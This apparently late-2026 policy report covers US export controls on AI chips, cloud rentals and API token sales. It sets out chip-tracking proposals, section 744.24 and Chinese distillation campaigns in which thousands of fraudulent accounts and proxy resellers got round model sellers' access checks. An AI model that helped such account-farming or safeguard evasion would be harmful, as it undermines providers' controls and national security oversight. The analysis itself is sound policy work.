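IAPS originally estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A later IAPS estimate, which Transformer reports, is considerably higher. It assumes 100–500 new servers near the world's major data centres, at about $25,000 a year each:

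**100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year**

**500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year**

The higher figure equals the price of about 31 AI servers at $400,000 each. Using existing cloud servers, like those in the H100 demonstration, could reduce the cost. CSET more recently assessed that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The landmarks may cost less than securing the firmware, keeping the registry up to date and investigating chips that fail to reply. BIS already has few people for such work.

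BIS has considered an incentive instead of a requirement. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a BIS scheme under which data-centre operators could get a general authorisation to receive chips if they showed that the chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS named delay checks as one possible method. The authorisation came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, so it provides little evidence of how buyers would respond. The idea is still attractive for places such as Malaysia, where faster licences for verified chips could give honest buyers a reason to cooperate.

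### Checking a chip's location and limiting its use

A location check doesn't show who is using a chip or what for. A chip could never leave Johor, pass every location check and still be used entirely to train a model for a Chinese company. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, user and use as three separate things to verify.

Some engineers have therefore proposed building stronger controls into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes functions that could limit how many AI chips an operator can connect, which would restrict the size of the models those chips could train together. Other designs would count a chip's operations and stop it at a set limit. Unlike location checks, which let a chip work normally wherever it is, these designs would give whoever controls the limits power over the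 owner's computing.

They are also much further from use. Ansari sorts 20 proposed hardware mechanisms into four groups, from those that regulators could deploy now to those that exist only as ideas. Meters that count operations on the chip fall into the second-lowest group, which means they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari compares three ways to build them:

- **Many small locks.** Each chip would contain about 10,000 security blocks, and each block would hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence. At under 40,000 transistors per block, they would add less than 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The number of blocks provides redundancy, but they would be spread across the chip's surface with no single protective barrier.
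- **A separate guard processor.** A second processor in a sealed enclosure would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and monitor all its instructions and data. It would be easier to protect physically, but one successful attack would defeat it, and no published study shows how much it would slow the chip down.
- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations and data transfers so that engineers can find faults. Using those counters would be cheapest. They would also be the easiest to manipulate, because they are accessible through firmware and Nvidia did not design them to resist their owner.

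Ansari suggests using the existing counters where cloud companies cooperate, and developing the guard processor for cases that need stronger proof. This division seems reasonable because a regulator dealing with Microsoft needs consistent figures more than it needs a sealed enclosure, whereas a company set up to smuggle chips would alter the counters.

Koopmanschap and Barten instead divide the work of a control system into three tasks: preventing misuse of the chips it monitors, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden existing chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if a dangerous AI system comes to need far fewer chips, because officials can follow each chip from the factory. Finding hidden chips becomes much harder as sites shrink. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.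 The 1,776 H100-equivalents in the Hao Global case would fit in a far smaller building.

The analysis considers only technical feasibility, not the resistance that tracking would meet from companies and governments. It still gives a strong reason to start tracking early. A location check added to new chips would do little about the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably already taken to China. But if the world's stock of chips keeps growing at its current rate, those chips will soon be a small part of it.

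### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to mandate tracking for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. By February 2026 it had 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House, according to *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper co-written by GeoComply, which sells location checks. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the House's defence bill now includes the act.

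The bill as introduced covers controlled AI chips and the computers that contain them. It would also make exporters report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation, as CSIS explains. This duty could be as important as the tracking itself, because a manufacturer that noticed thousands of chips were not responding could no longer discuss the problem only with its customer.

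In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version, which Rehman quotes. It would apply to covered chips sent to any foreign country, including allies, and to transfers within those countries. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the approved site.

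The Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms are acceptable. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as inspections, statements by companies and pings. The law's usefulness would depend largely on this choice. A smuggler who has already signed a false end-user statement could also sign a false location statement, so relying on company statements would add little to the present system. The bill requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", so the department could accept less reliable methods.

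CSET recommends using that flexibility at first by letting companies try different methods during a test period. BIS could then require the best methods or keep the choice open. This would avoid committing to an unproven system, but the test period needs to have a fixed end and include deliberate attempts to cheat the methods. Otherwise companies could keep whichever method causes them the least trouble.

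The original bill set a 180-day deadline. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened it and argues that the Commerce Department should act well before the new deadline. At the industry's current pace, companies would sell more computing power in that year than existed when the law passed. Much of it would stay in the United States, but the rest could leave without any tracking mechanism.

The bill also focuses on openly exported chips. A smuggler could buy servers inside the United States and ship them abroad under a false description, as prosecutors allege in some cases. Those chips would have location checks only if Nvidia built them into everything it sold. It might well do so, because maintaining separate firmware for American customers would be inconvenient.

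According to Transformer, neither the act nor delay-based checking requires a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. A missing chip would therefore trigger an investigation but keep running. This makes the law less effective against smugglers but also safer, because nobody could use the tracking system to shut down a hospital's or a rival company's computers.

### Industry's objections and the replies

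Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Nvidia's chief executive now accepts that smuggling happens. Industry groups have instead argued about whether tracking would work, how much it would cost and how foreign customers would react.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

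Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, but Nvidia's own announcement less than three weeks later supports him. Nvidia evidently thinks the location tool works, since it requires foreign neoclouds to use it. A narrower version of the industry association's objection still has some force. Checking 100,000 chips for willing customers is easier than checking millions when some owners are trying to cheat, and nobody has shown publicly that the harder task can be done.

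How soon chips could be ready depends on whether they need new hardware. Major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, which would make even the one-year deadline unrealistic. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. IAPS estimates that a software rollout could take as little as six months. The two timescales are compatible because a software update could provide a basic check for recent chips, and later designs could protect the keys better.

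Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that the bill does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. Owners have legitimate reasons to move servers, such as repairs or a new data centre, and a regulator could mistake these moves for smuggling. A registry would prevent many of these false alarms, but it would mean more paperwork for honest owners. The 2025 paper on hardware-enabled mechanisms argues that tracking could instead reduce paperwork, because owners could use reliable location data as proof of compliance.

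Some people object on security grounds that a tracking system might do more than locate chips. When China's internet regulator raised such concerns about the H20, Nvidia replied that its chips should not contain back doors or kill switches. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says location software would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not the models or data on it. It adds that chip operators already collect more detailed information, such as power use and temperature.

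That answers worries about privacy well, but worries about control less completely. A foreign government may accept that today's software reports only a location and still fear that a later update will do more. The system would be easier to trust if independent parties ran the landmarks, the software were open to inspection, and the law explicitly banned kill switches. Each of these measures would also make it harder for Washington to expand the system later, which a cautious buyer would want.

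If buyers remain suspicious, some may turn to Huawei, which would weaken both Nvidia's business and American influence over AI. For now they have little opportunity, because Huawei's chips are less advanced and in short supply. TSMC's advanced production lines are also fully booked, so Nvidia could probably sell a rejected chip to someone else. The risk will grow if Chinese production catches up. A tracking system that foreign customers already trusted would then be more useful than one introduced in a hurry.

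## Controls on renting computing power through the cloud

A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia does not need to smuggle them, and a location check would not detect the rental because the chips stay where they are supposed to be. Until November 2026, US law allowed most such rentals, even of chips the company could not legally buy.

### Why renting did not count as exporting

US export law gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. When an engineer in Beijing runs a program on a rented server in Johor, only data crosses the border, and BIS decided long ago that the company renting out the server has not exported it.

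BIS set out this view in advisory opinions, letters that apply the rules to particular facts. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three of them. In 2009 BIS concluded that a supplier of computing capacity is not the exporter of data its customer produces and sends abroad. In 2011 it added that the supplier therefore needs no export licence for foreign IT staff who can see that data. In 2014 it decided that letting customers use a program in the cloud is not an export of the software, provided they do not download it. The 2009 opinion also said that the export rules do not cover the sale of computing capacity, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

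The opinions suited ordinary cloud services, which could sign up foreign customers without a licence for each one. BIS left them in place when it began to restrict AI chips in 2022, so a Chinese company needed a licence to buy an H100 but not to rent one.

US rules placed some limits on cloud rentals. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (July 2026) warned cloud companies that Americans who support certain activities may need a licence, regardless of who owns the chips. BIS had said in May 2025 that these activities could include training a model for a Chinese customer's weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could also attach conditions to chip export licences, but it had seldom done so to restrict rentals, according to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Chip sales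 to Malaysia or Indonesia needed no licence at the time, so BIS could not attach conditions to them.

### How Chinese companies used data centres abroad

In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, The Wall Street Journal reported that June. The drives held data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, where the engineers planned to train the model before taking it home. The company had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore and later set up a Malaysian company with local directors and an offshore parent. If each server held eight H100s, the company was renting about 2,400 chips.

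Other Chinese companies rented more openly. Tan describes two of the deals:

- INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre for financial and scientific AI.
- Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s.

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their newest language models in Southeast Asia. The technology news site TechSpot reports that a steady move to foreign data centres began in April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20 chip. A data-centre executive in Singapore called renting abroad "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware legally.

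Nobody knows how much US computing power China rents through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the most likely figure at about 670,000 H100-equivalents, if press reports and company statements are accurate. That is almost the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, and it would raise China's compute by about 60%, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. ChinaTalk analysts estimate about 1 million. Both estimates are based on announced deals, which may include data centres that are not yet running.

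Chinese companies could also legally rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks some probably do, but most prefer other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

Washington had reasons to tolerate this. A Chinese developer that trains on an American company's servers may reveal something about its progress, since US surveillance law lets the government obtain foreigners' data from American cloud companies. Rented access is also easy to withdraw, so the United States can threaten to cut it off. Tan points out that it can carry out this threat only once, and that doing so would push China to make more of its own chips. These arguments are strongest for American providers. The United States would learn much less from a rental between a Chinese company and an Indonesian one.

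### What a cloud provider can see and do

A cloud company knows a good deal about its customers without reading their data. To bill them, it needs a name, a means of payment, and a record of how many chips each customer used and for how long. It can multiply the number of chips by their TPP to work out how much computing power each customer is renting. Power use and network traffic also offer clues about whether a customer is doing training or inference, though not about what the model is for. Training keeps a large group of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while inference tends to rise and fall with users' daily routine.

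Providers generally say that they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, though Tan notes that they have the technical means. Customers can make monitoring harder by using a mode on Nvidia's H100 and later chips that keeps data encrypted outside the processor. The provider can still count the chips in use but cannot easily read the data.

Co-location companies, which rent out space, power and cooling to firms that bring their own servers, see much less. A co-location company knows its tenant and how much electricity the tenant uses, but perhaps not who rents the servers from the tenant.

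Providers can also suspend an account within minutes, whereas BIS can't retrieve a chip that is already in Shenzhen. But suspension affects only future use, so a customer that has already downloaded its trained model keeps it.

### Customer checks and their critics

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues proposed using these abilities to make cloud providers intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Providers would protect valuable models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell regulators and sometimes enforce rules by refusing service. Banks already play a similar role in preventing money laundering.

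The US Commerce Department had proposed part of this in January 2024. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to identify every foreign customer, including the people who owned or controlled it, and record contact details, payment methods and internet addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers that trained very large models. The executive order behind the proposal provisionally set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule.

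It would have covered only US providers and their resellers, so it would have missed much of the problem, including Malaysian cloud companies with no American parent that weren't reselling a US provider's services. But it would have produced records that the US government still lacks. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without some form of customer check, the government cannot know how China uses rented compute or how companies evade existing rules.

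The strength of the privacy objection depends on what providers have to look at. Checking names and chip-hours mostly uses records they already keep. Requiring identity documents from every foreign customer is harder to justify, since nearly all of them rent far too little to train an advanced model. Tan suggests limiting the strictest checks to listed companies, their affiliates and customers above a compute threshold. Inspecting what customers run would be much more intrusive and could expose trade secrets as well as personal data. It would also give foreign customers who already worry about US surveillance another reason to go elsewhere.

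Evasion is the harder problem. A customer can divide its work among several providers, rent through a shell company or use a virtual private network to hide its location. The Malaysian company in the suitcase case had local directors and an offshore parent, so a check of the local company register might have shown no link to China. Providers also have a financial reason not to investigate, because they earn money from these customers and tracing an offshore parent costs money. Some providers, such as Megaspeed, are themselves suspected of smuggling.

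### What section 744.24 requires

The remote-access control of November 2026, section 744.24 of the export regulations, regulates the chips instead of the rental and leaves the old advisory opinions partly intact. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers AI chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if the data centre rents too much compute to Chinese companies. BIS reviews applications case by case. The control also applies to US-owned data centres in the five newly listed countries.

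The requirement depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoided finding out. A distributor therefore can't protect itself by not asking who will use the servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects "robust due diligence", including on indirect owners.

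The rule then applies the usual headquarters test to the data centre's customers. It covers Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore but not a Singaporean bank with a branch in Shanghai. It also covers indirect supply, so an operator can't avoid the rule by renting to a local reseller that it knows is serving Alibaba.

The limit is a combined TPP of 12,000,000. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to compute for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another, which makes it less clear whether ten small Chinese customers count together. A cautious operator would count them together.

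The limit also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several connected buildings. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping customers covered by the rule separate from others. An operator might also reduce its total by disconnecting its sites, though they would then run less efficiently.

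The control still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre later starts renting more computing power to Chinese companies than the limit allows, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. The licence is required because US rules treat a change of end use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips haven't moved. BIS also removed the usual allowance for foreign-made products with a small share of American content, so a US chip is still controlled when it is installed in a foreign server.

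Commercial recommender systems are exempt because BIS does not think that choosing videos or products poses the same threat to national security. The distinction is sensible in principle, but the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and companies such as ByteDance do both kinds of work. To rely on the exemption, a provider needs to know what its customer is running, which requires the kind of monitoring that privacy critics oppose.

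Data centres that already rented more than the limit to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that needs new chips every year, but less so for one that plans to run its existing servers until they wear out. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity for five to seven years. Many operators will therefore have to choose between breaking a contract and risking their supply of new chips.

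The day after the rule's release, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that China's commerce ministry had promised countermeasures if the United States enforced it. Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad, according to Chan (2026) in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

### How much computing the limit allows

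The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,800). Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Training runs typically achieve around 40% of peak speed, and 90 days is about 7.78 million seconds:

**760 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations**

Nvidia's previous generation of rack has 72 Blackwell GPUs with a TPP of about 36,000 each, for a total of 2.6 million. At most four of these racks fit under the limit. In 90 days, four racks would perform about 2.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at 16 bits.

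A single Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's current rack, is either just under the limit or over it, depending on which speed BIS counts. Nvidia lists it at 2.52 million trillion 4-bit operations per second for training and 3.6 million trillion for inference. Multiplying by four gives a TPP of 10.1 million or 14.4 million. If a developer could do all its training at 4 bits and still reach 40% of peak speed, which would be difficult, one rack would perform 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days, more than three times the figure for 760 H100s at 16 bits.

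The table compares the 760 H100s with some known training runs. The DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from a standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per training token, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. The GPT-4 and Grok 4 figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Training run or threshold | Operations | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 4 months |
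| EU threshold for extra duties | 10<sup>25</sup> | About 13 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | About 2 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | About 53 years |

The limit therefore prevents a Chinese company from training one of the largest models at a single data centre without a licence. It still allows the company to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, adapt an existing model or serve a moderate number of users.

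All the known rentals were well above the limit. The 300 servers in Malaysia would have had about three times the permitted TPP, INF Tech's chips about seven times, and Tencent's about 45 times. At 40% of peak speed, INF Tech's 2,300 chips could perform 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days, enough to train DeepSeek-V3 almost five times. Tan doubts that individual renters matter much, arguing that these chips were enough to adjust an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. That is true of the very largest models, but not of DeepSeek-V3.

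### Dividing demand among providers

The limit applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, not to everything a customer rents. A Chinese company could stay under it by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. Together the 7,000 chips would perform about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days, roughly as many as it took to train GPT-4.

Using all ten sites for one training run would be hard, because connections between cities are far slower than those inside a building. Researchers have reduced how much data must pass between sites, but mostly for smaller models. Many other jobs don't need fast connections between sites. A company can test ten designs at ten sites, use some sites to generate training data, or serve a different group of users from each.

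If the customer connected the sites with its own software, the sites might count as linked data centres. But the providers might not know about each other, and the licence requirement applies only if they know. Only someone with records from all ten could see the total. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to identify such customers but not to report every rental, so it might not have revealed the total either.

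A lower limit would make splitting less convenient, but it would affect a larger number of ordinary customers. One current rack already comes close to the existing limit.

### Why lawyers contest the rule

BIS has clear authority to require a licence when someone ships a chip to a new data centre, and it has used end-use controls for decades. Its claim to authority is weaker when the chip has been in Malaysia for two years and only the owner's customers have changed. BIS then has to argue that renting to a new customer is a transfer, even though it had told the industry since 2009 that selling computing capacity was outside its rules. The Wiley alert concludes that the new rule narrows that position considerably without entirely overturning it.

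Opponents can also quote Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsored a bill to control remote access. According to Latham & Watkins, he argued that the bill was necessary because BIS had "no authority to require a license" in such cases. The government could answer, more convincingly for new shipments than for old ones, that he was talking about the rental itself, while BIS regulates the movement and use of the chips.

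Morrison Foerster also call BIS's assertions about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule "significant but contestable". As recently as July, Freshfields had described the same business as generally lawful. If BIS tried to punish past rentals, companies could cite BIS's own opinions in their defence.

The rule's unusual origin may add to the confusion. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Courts may not settle these questions soon, because the 2018 export control law exempts BIS from most of the usual judicial review of government agencies. A judge might first consider them when BIS tries to fine someone.

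### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote access, so it could control the rental of chips directly, including chips inside the United States. Section 744.24 doesn't cover those chips because a chip that goes from an American seller to a data centre in Virginia has not been exported. Tan argues for closing both gaps together, since Chinese companies that lose access to data centres abroad may turn to American ones.

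The House of Representatives first passed a version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new one in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden had introduced a narrower Senate bill the month before:

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person's | That of governments, companies and people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with Hong Kong and Macau |
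| Access to what | Anything subject to US export rules | Items on the control list |
| Through what | Any network connection | Rented infrastructure only |
| Which uses | Any that the Commerce Secretary finds could pose a serious risk | Examples include training models for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or repressive surveillance |

Some House members may have thought they were voting for something closer to the Senate version. Representative Michael Baumgartner said in the debate that the bill defined remote access as access by people from the countries of concern (*Remote Access Security Act*, Congressional Record, 2026), but the House text lists no countries.

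The Senate text covers customers that rent bare servers and install their own software. It doesn't cover customers that use a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines and the customer submits data and a training job, even though both kinds of customer can end up with the same model. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms. The House text is broad enough to cover finished software as well, which could give BIS power over access to AI models.

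Neither text would restrict any rental by itself. BIS would have to decide which chips, customers and uses need a licence. Under the House text, it would also have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval. The House text also covers access on a "negligent" basis, so a provider could face civil penalties for failing to notice who its customer was. Criminal cases would still require the same proof of intent.

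Freshfields suggested in July that the act might pass as part of the annual defence bill. According to Chris McGuire, the text that negotiators released on 8 December would require licences for remote access.

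## Controls on selling model output by the token

A company that rents a server installs its own software and keeps any model it trains, while a company that buys tokens only sends text to someone else's model and never learns which chips ran it. The seller keeps the model's weights and decides where to run them. The seller can also read the text unless it has agreed not to store it, so it knows more than a cloud company about what its customers are doing. Sellers themselves impose most of the restrictions on these sales.

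### From chip-hours to tokens

DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for one day of its service in February 2025. It ran its models on an average of about 1,814 H800 chips, which read 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour:

**1,814 × 24 × $2 ≈ $87,000 a day**

**$87,000 / 168,000 million output tokens ≈ $0.52 per million**

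That cost includes processing the input. Each chip-hour yielded about 3.9 million output tokens. Chip rents have risen since then and newer chips are faster, so these figures are only a rough guide to costs in late 2026.

Prices for the best models are much higher. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Opus probably costs more to run than DeepSeek's models, and its price also has to cover idle chips and research. According to Epoch AI, research and development used about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. A buyer of tokens therefore pays largely for the model and only partly for chip time.

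A buyer can get much of that value from a small purchase through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). In January 2025 DeepSeek reported distilling its R1 model into several smaller ones with about 800,000 examples. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a US mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without a teacher. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, the whole set would cost about $100,000 at the Opus price.

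### What a seller can restrict

**Country and ownership.** OpenAI and Google offer their APIs only in listed countries, which exclude mainland China and Hong Kong. A country list alone does not exclude a Chinese company's office in Singapore, so in September 2025 Anthropic also began refusing companies that are more than 50% held, directly or indirectly, by owners in China or another unsupported country. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives national security as the reason. All three companies also forbid customers from using model output to build competing models.

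**Identity checks.** Since 2025 OpenAI has required developers to provide a government identity document before using some of its advanced models, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more selective approach, in which the company asks for identification when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Most customers are then spared a check, but a careful reseller may also avoid one.

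A usage limit on each account does little against a buyer with thousands of accounts. Anthropic says the Chinese developer Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, fewer than many office workers make.

A single prompt from a coordinated campaign of misuse can look like ordinary work, so sellers look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical prompts. This monitoring is weaker when a customer has a zero-retention agreement, under which the seller does not store the text.

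**Account closure.** A seller can close an account at once, but a determined customer finds a way to regain access. When Anthropic banned a platform that supplied Claude to life-science researchers in unsupported countries, the operator regained access within days. Alibaba lost a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

Some buyers never deal with the seller. Proxy services buy access in a permitted country, resell it in China, and in some cases save the conversations and sell those too. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought such transcripts from data vendors, so closing SenseTime's accounts would not have stopped it from getting them.

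Making the output less useful to copy may work better than trying to identify every buyer. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from the well-guarded Fable model. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, so protecting one seller's model partly shifted the problem to a competitor.

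### The distillation figures of 2026

Anthropic made its first large disclosure in February 2026, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's reply. It attributed 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The company's September report gave much larger numbers:

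| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap in May and early June, so they should not be added together. The increase suggests that the campaign grew after the period described to the senators, or that Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

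Even the largest campaign, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, would have cost only about $15 million at Opus 4.6 prices if each exchange had 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. Tencent's deal to rent 15,000 B200s in Japan costs 80 times as much.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because "executing this extraction at scale requires access to advanced chips". The arithmetic only partly supports this. On the same assumptions, Alibaba collected about 300 billion output tokens. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on them once would take about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or less than three days on 760 H100s. But distillation needs a strong base model to start from, and many developers follow it with long rounds of trial-and-error training. Training the base model and running those later rounds each take far more computing power than the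 distillation itself.

Other American sources have made similar accusations. US agencies, including the National Security Agency, named six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September, but gives no volumes.

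The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when the technology site TechInformed covered the February claims, and Alibaba did not answer a request from the state newspaper Global Times in June. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The technique is common, as Anthropic also says, and the dispute is over fake accounts and training on a competitor's output without permission.

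There are better reasons to be cautious about the figures. Anthropic competes with these companies, campaigns for export controls and has not published the underlying account records. The number of new training examples was also smaller than the total number of exchanges, because Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as the work of its own Kimi model, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

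No one has measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that these models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. It cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how they stay so close with much less compute. Chinese developers also publish original research, and a student model's test scores do not show which of its skills came from a teacher.

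The disclosures are also awkward for American sellers, because foreign customers who never tried to copy anything may conclude that an American model company can read what they send it. To trace the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded, Anthropic examined material that included Chinese surveillance data and passwords for a Russian government database.

### The US control on model weights

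The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced 4E091, the only US export classification written for AI models. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) limited the control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", so it excluded models that anyone could download.

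AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text of a US rule that would have controlled model weights trained abroad on controlled chips. It would have covered a model trained in Johor on Nvidia chips, and any version of that model that another company later modified. Companies from the United States and 18 partner countries could still have moved weights to most of the world without a licence if they stored them securely. The rule also directed cloud companies to ask certain foreign customers whether they planned to export the models they were training.

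None of this covered the sale of model output. A developer could have kept its weights in Virginia and sold tokens in most countries without triggering 4E091. BIS removed the unenforced control in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. The terms for selling H200s to China still include a small part of the restriction on transferring weights. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, if the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must confirm that nobody will pass weights trained on them to users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

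### The Fable and Mythos letter

The US government has restricted access to a model's answers once, and it did so without issuing a rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls applying export controls to model access unprecedented. Even foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States needed a licence. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Few online sellers know every user's nationality, so an order restricting foreigners' access can easily lead a seller to cut off all its customers.

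Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, yet applied to every foreigner. To treat use inside the United States as an export, the government must show a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, but Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights or code.

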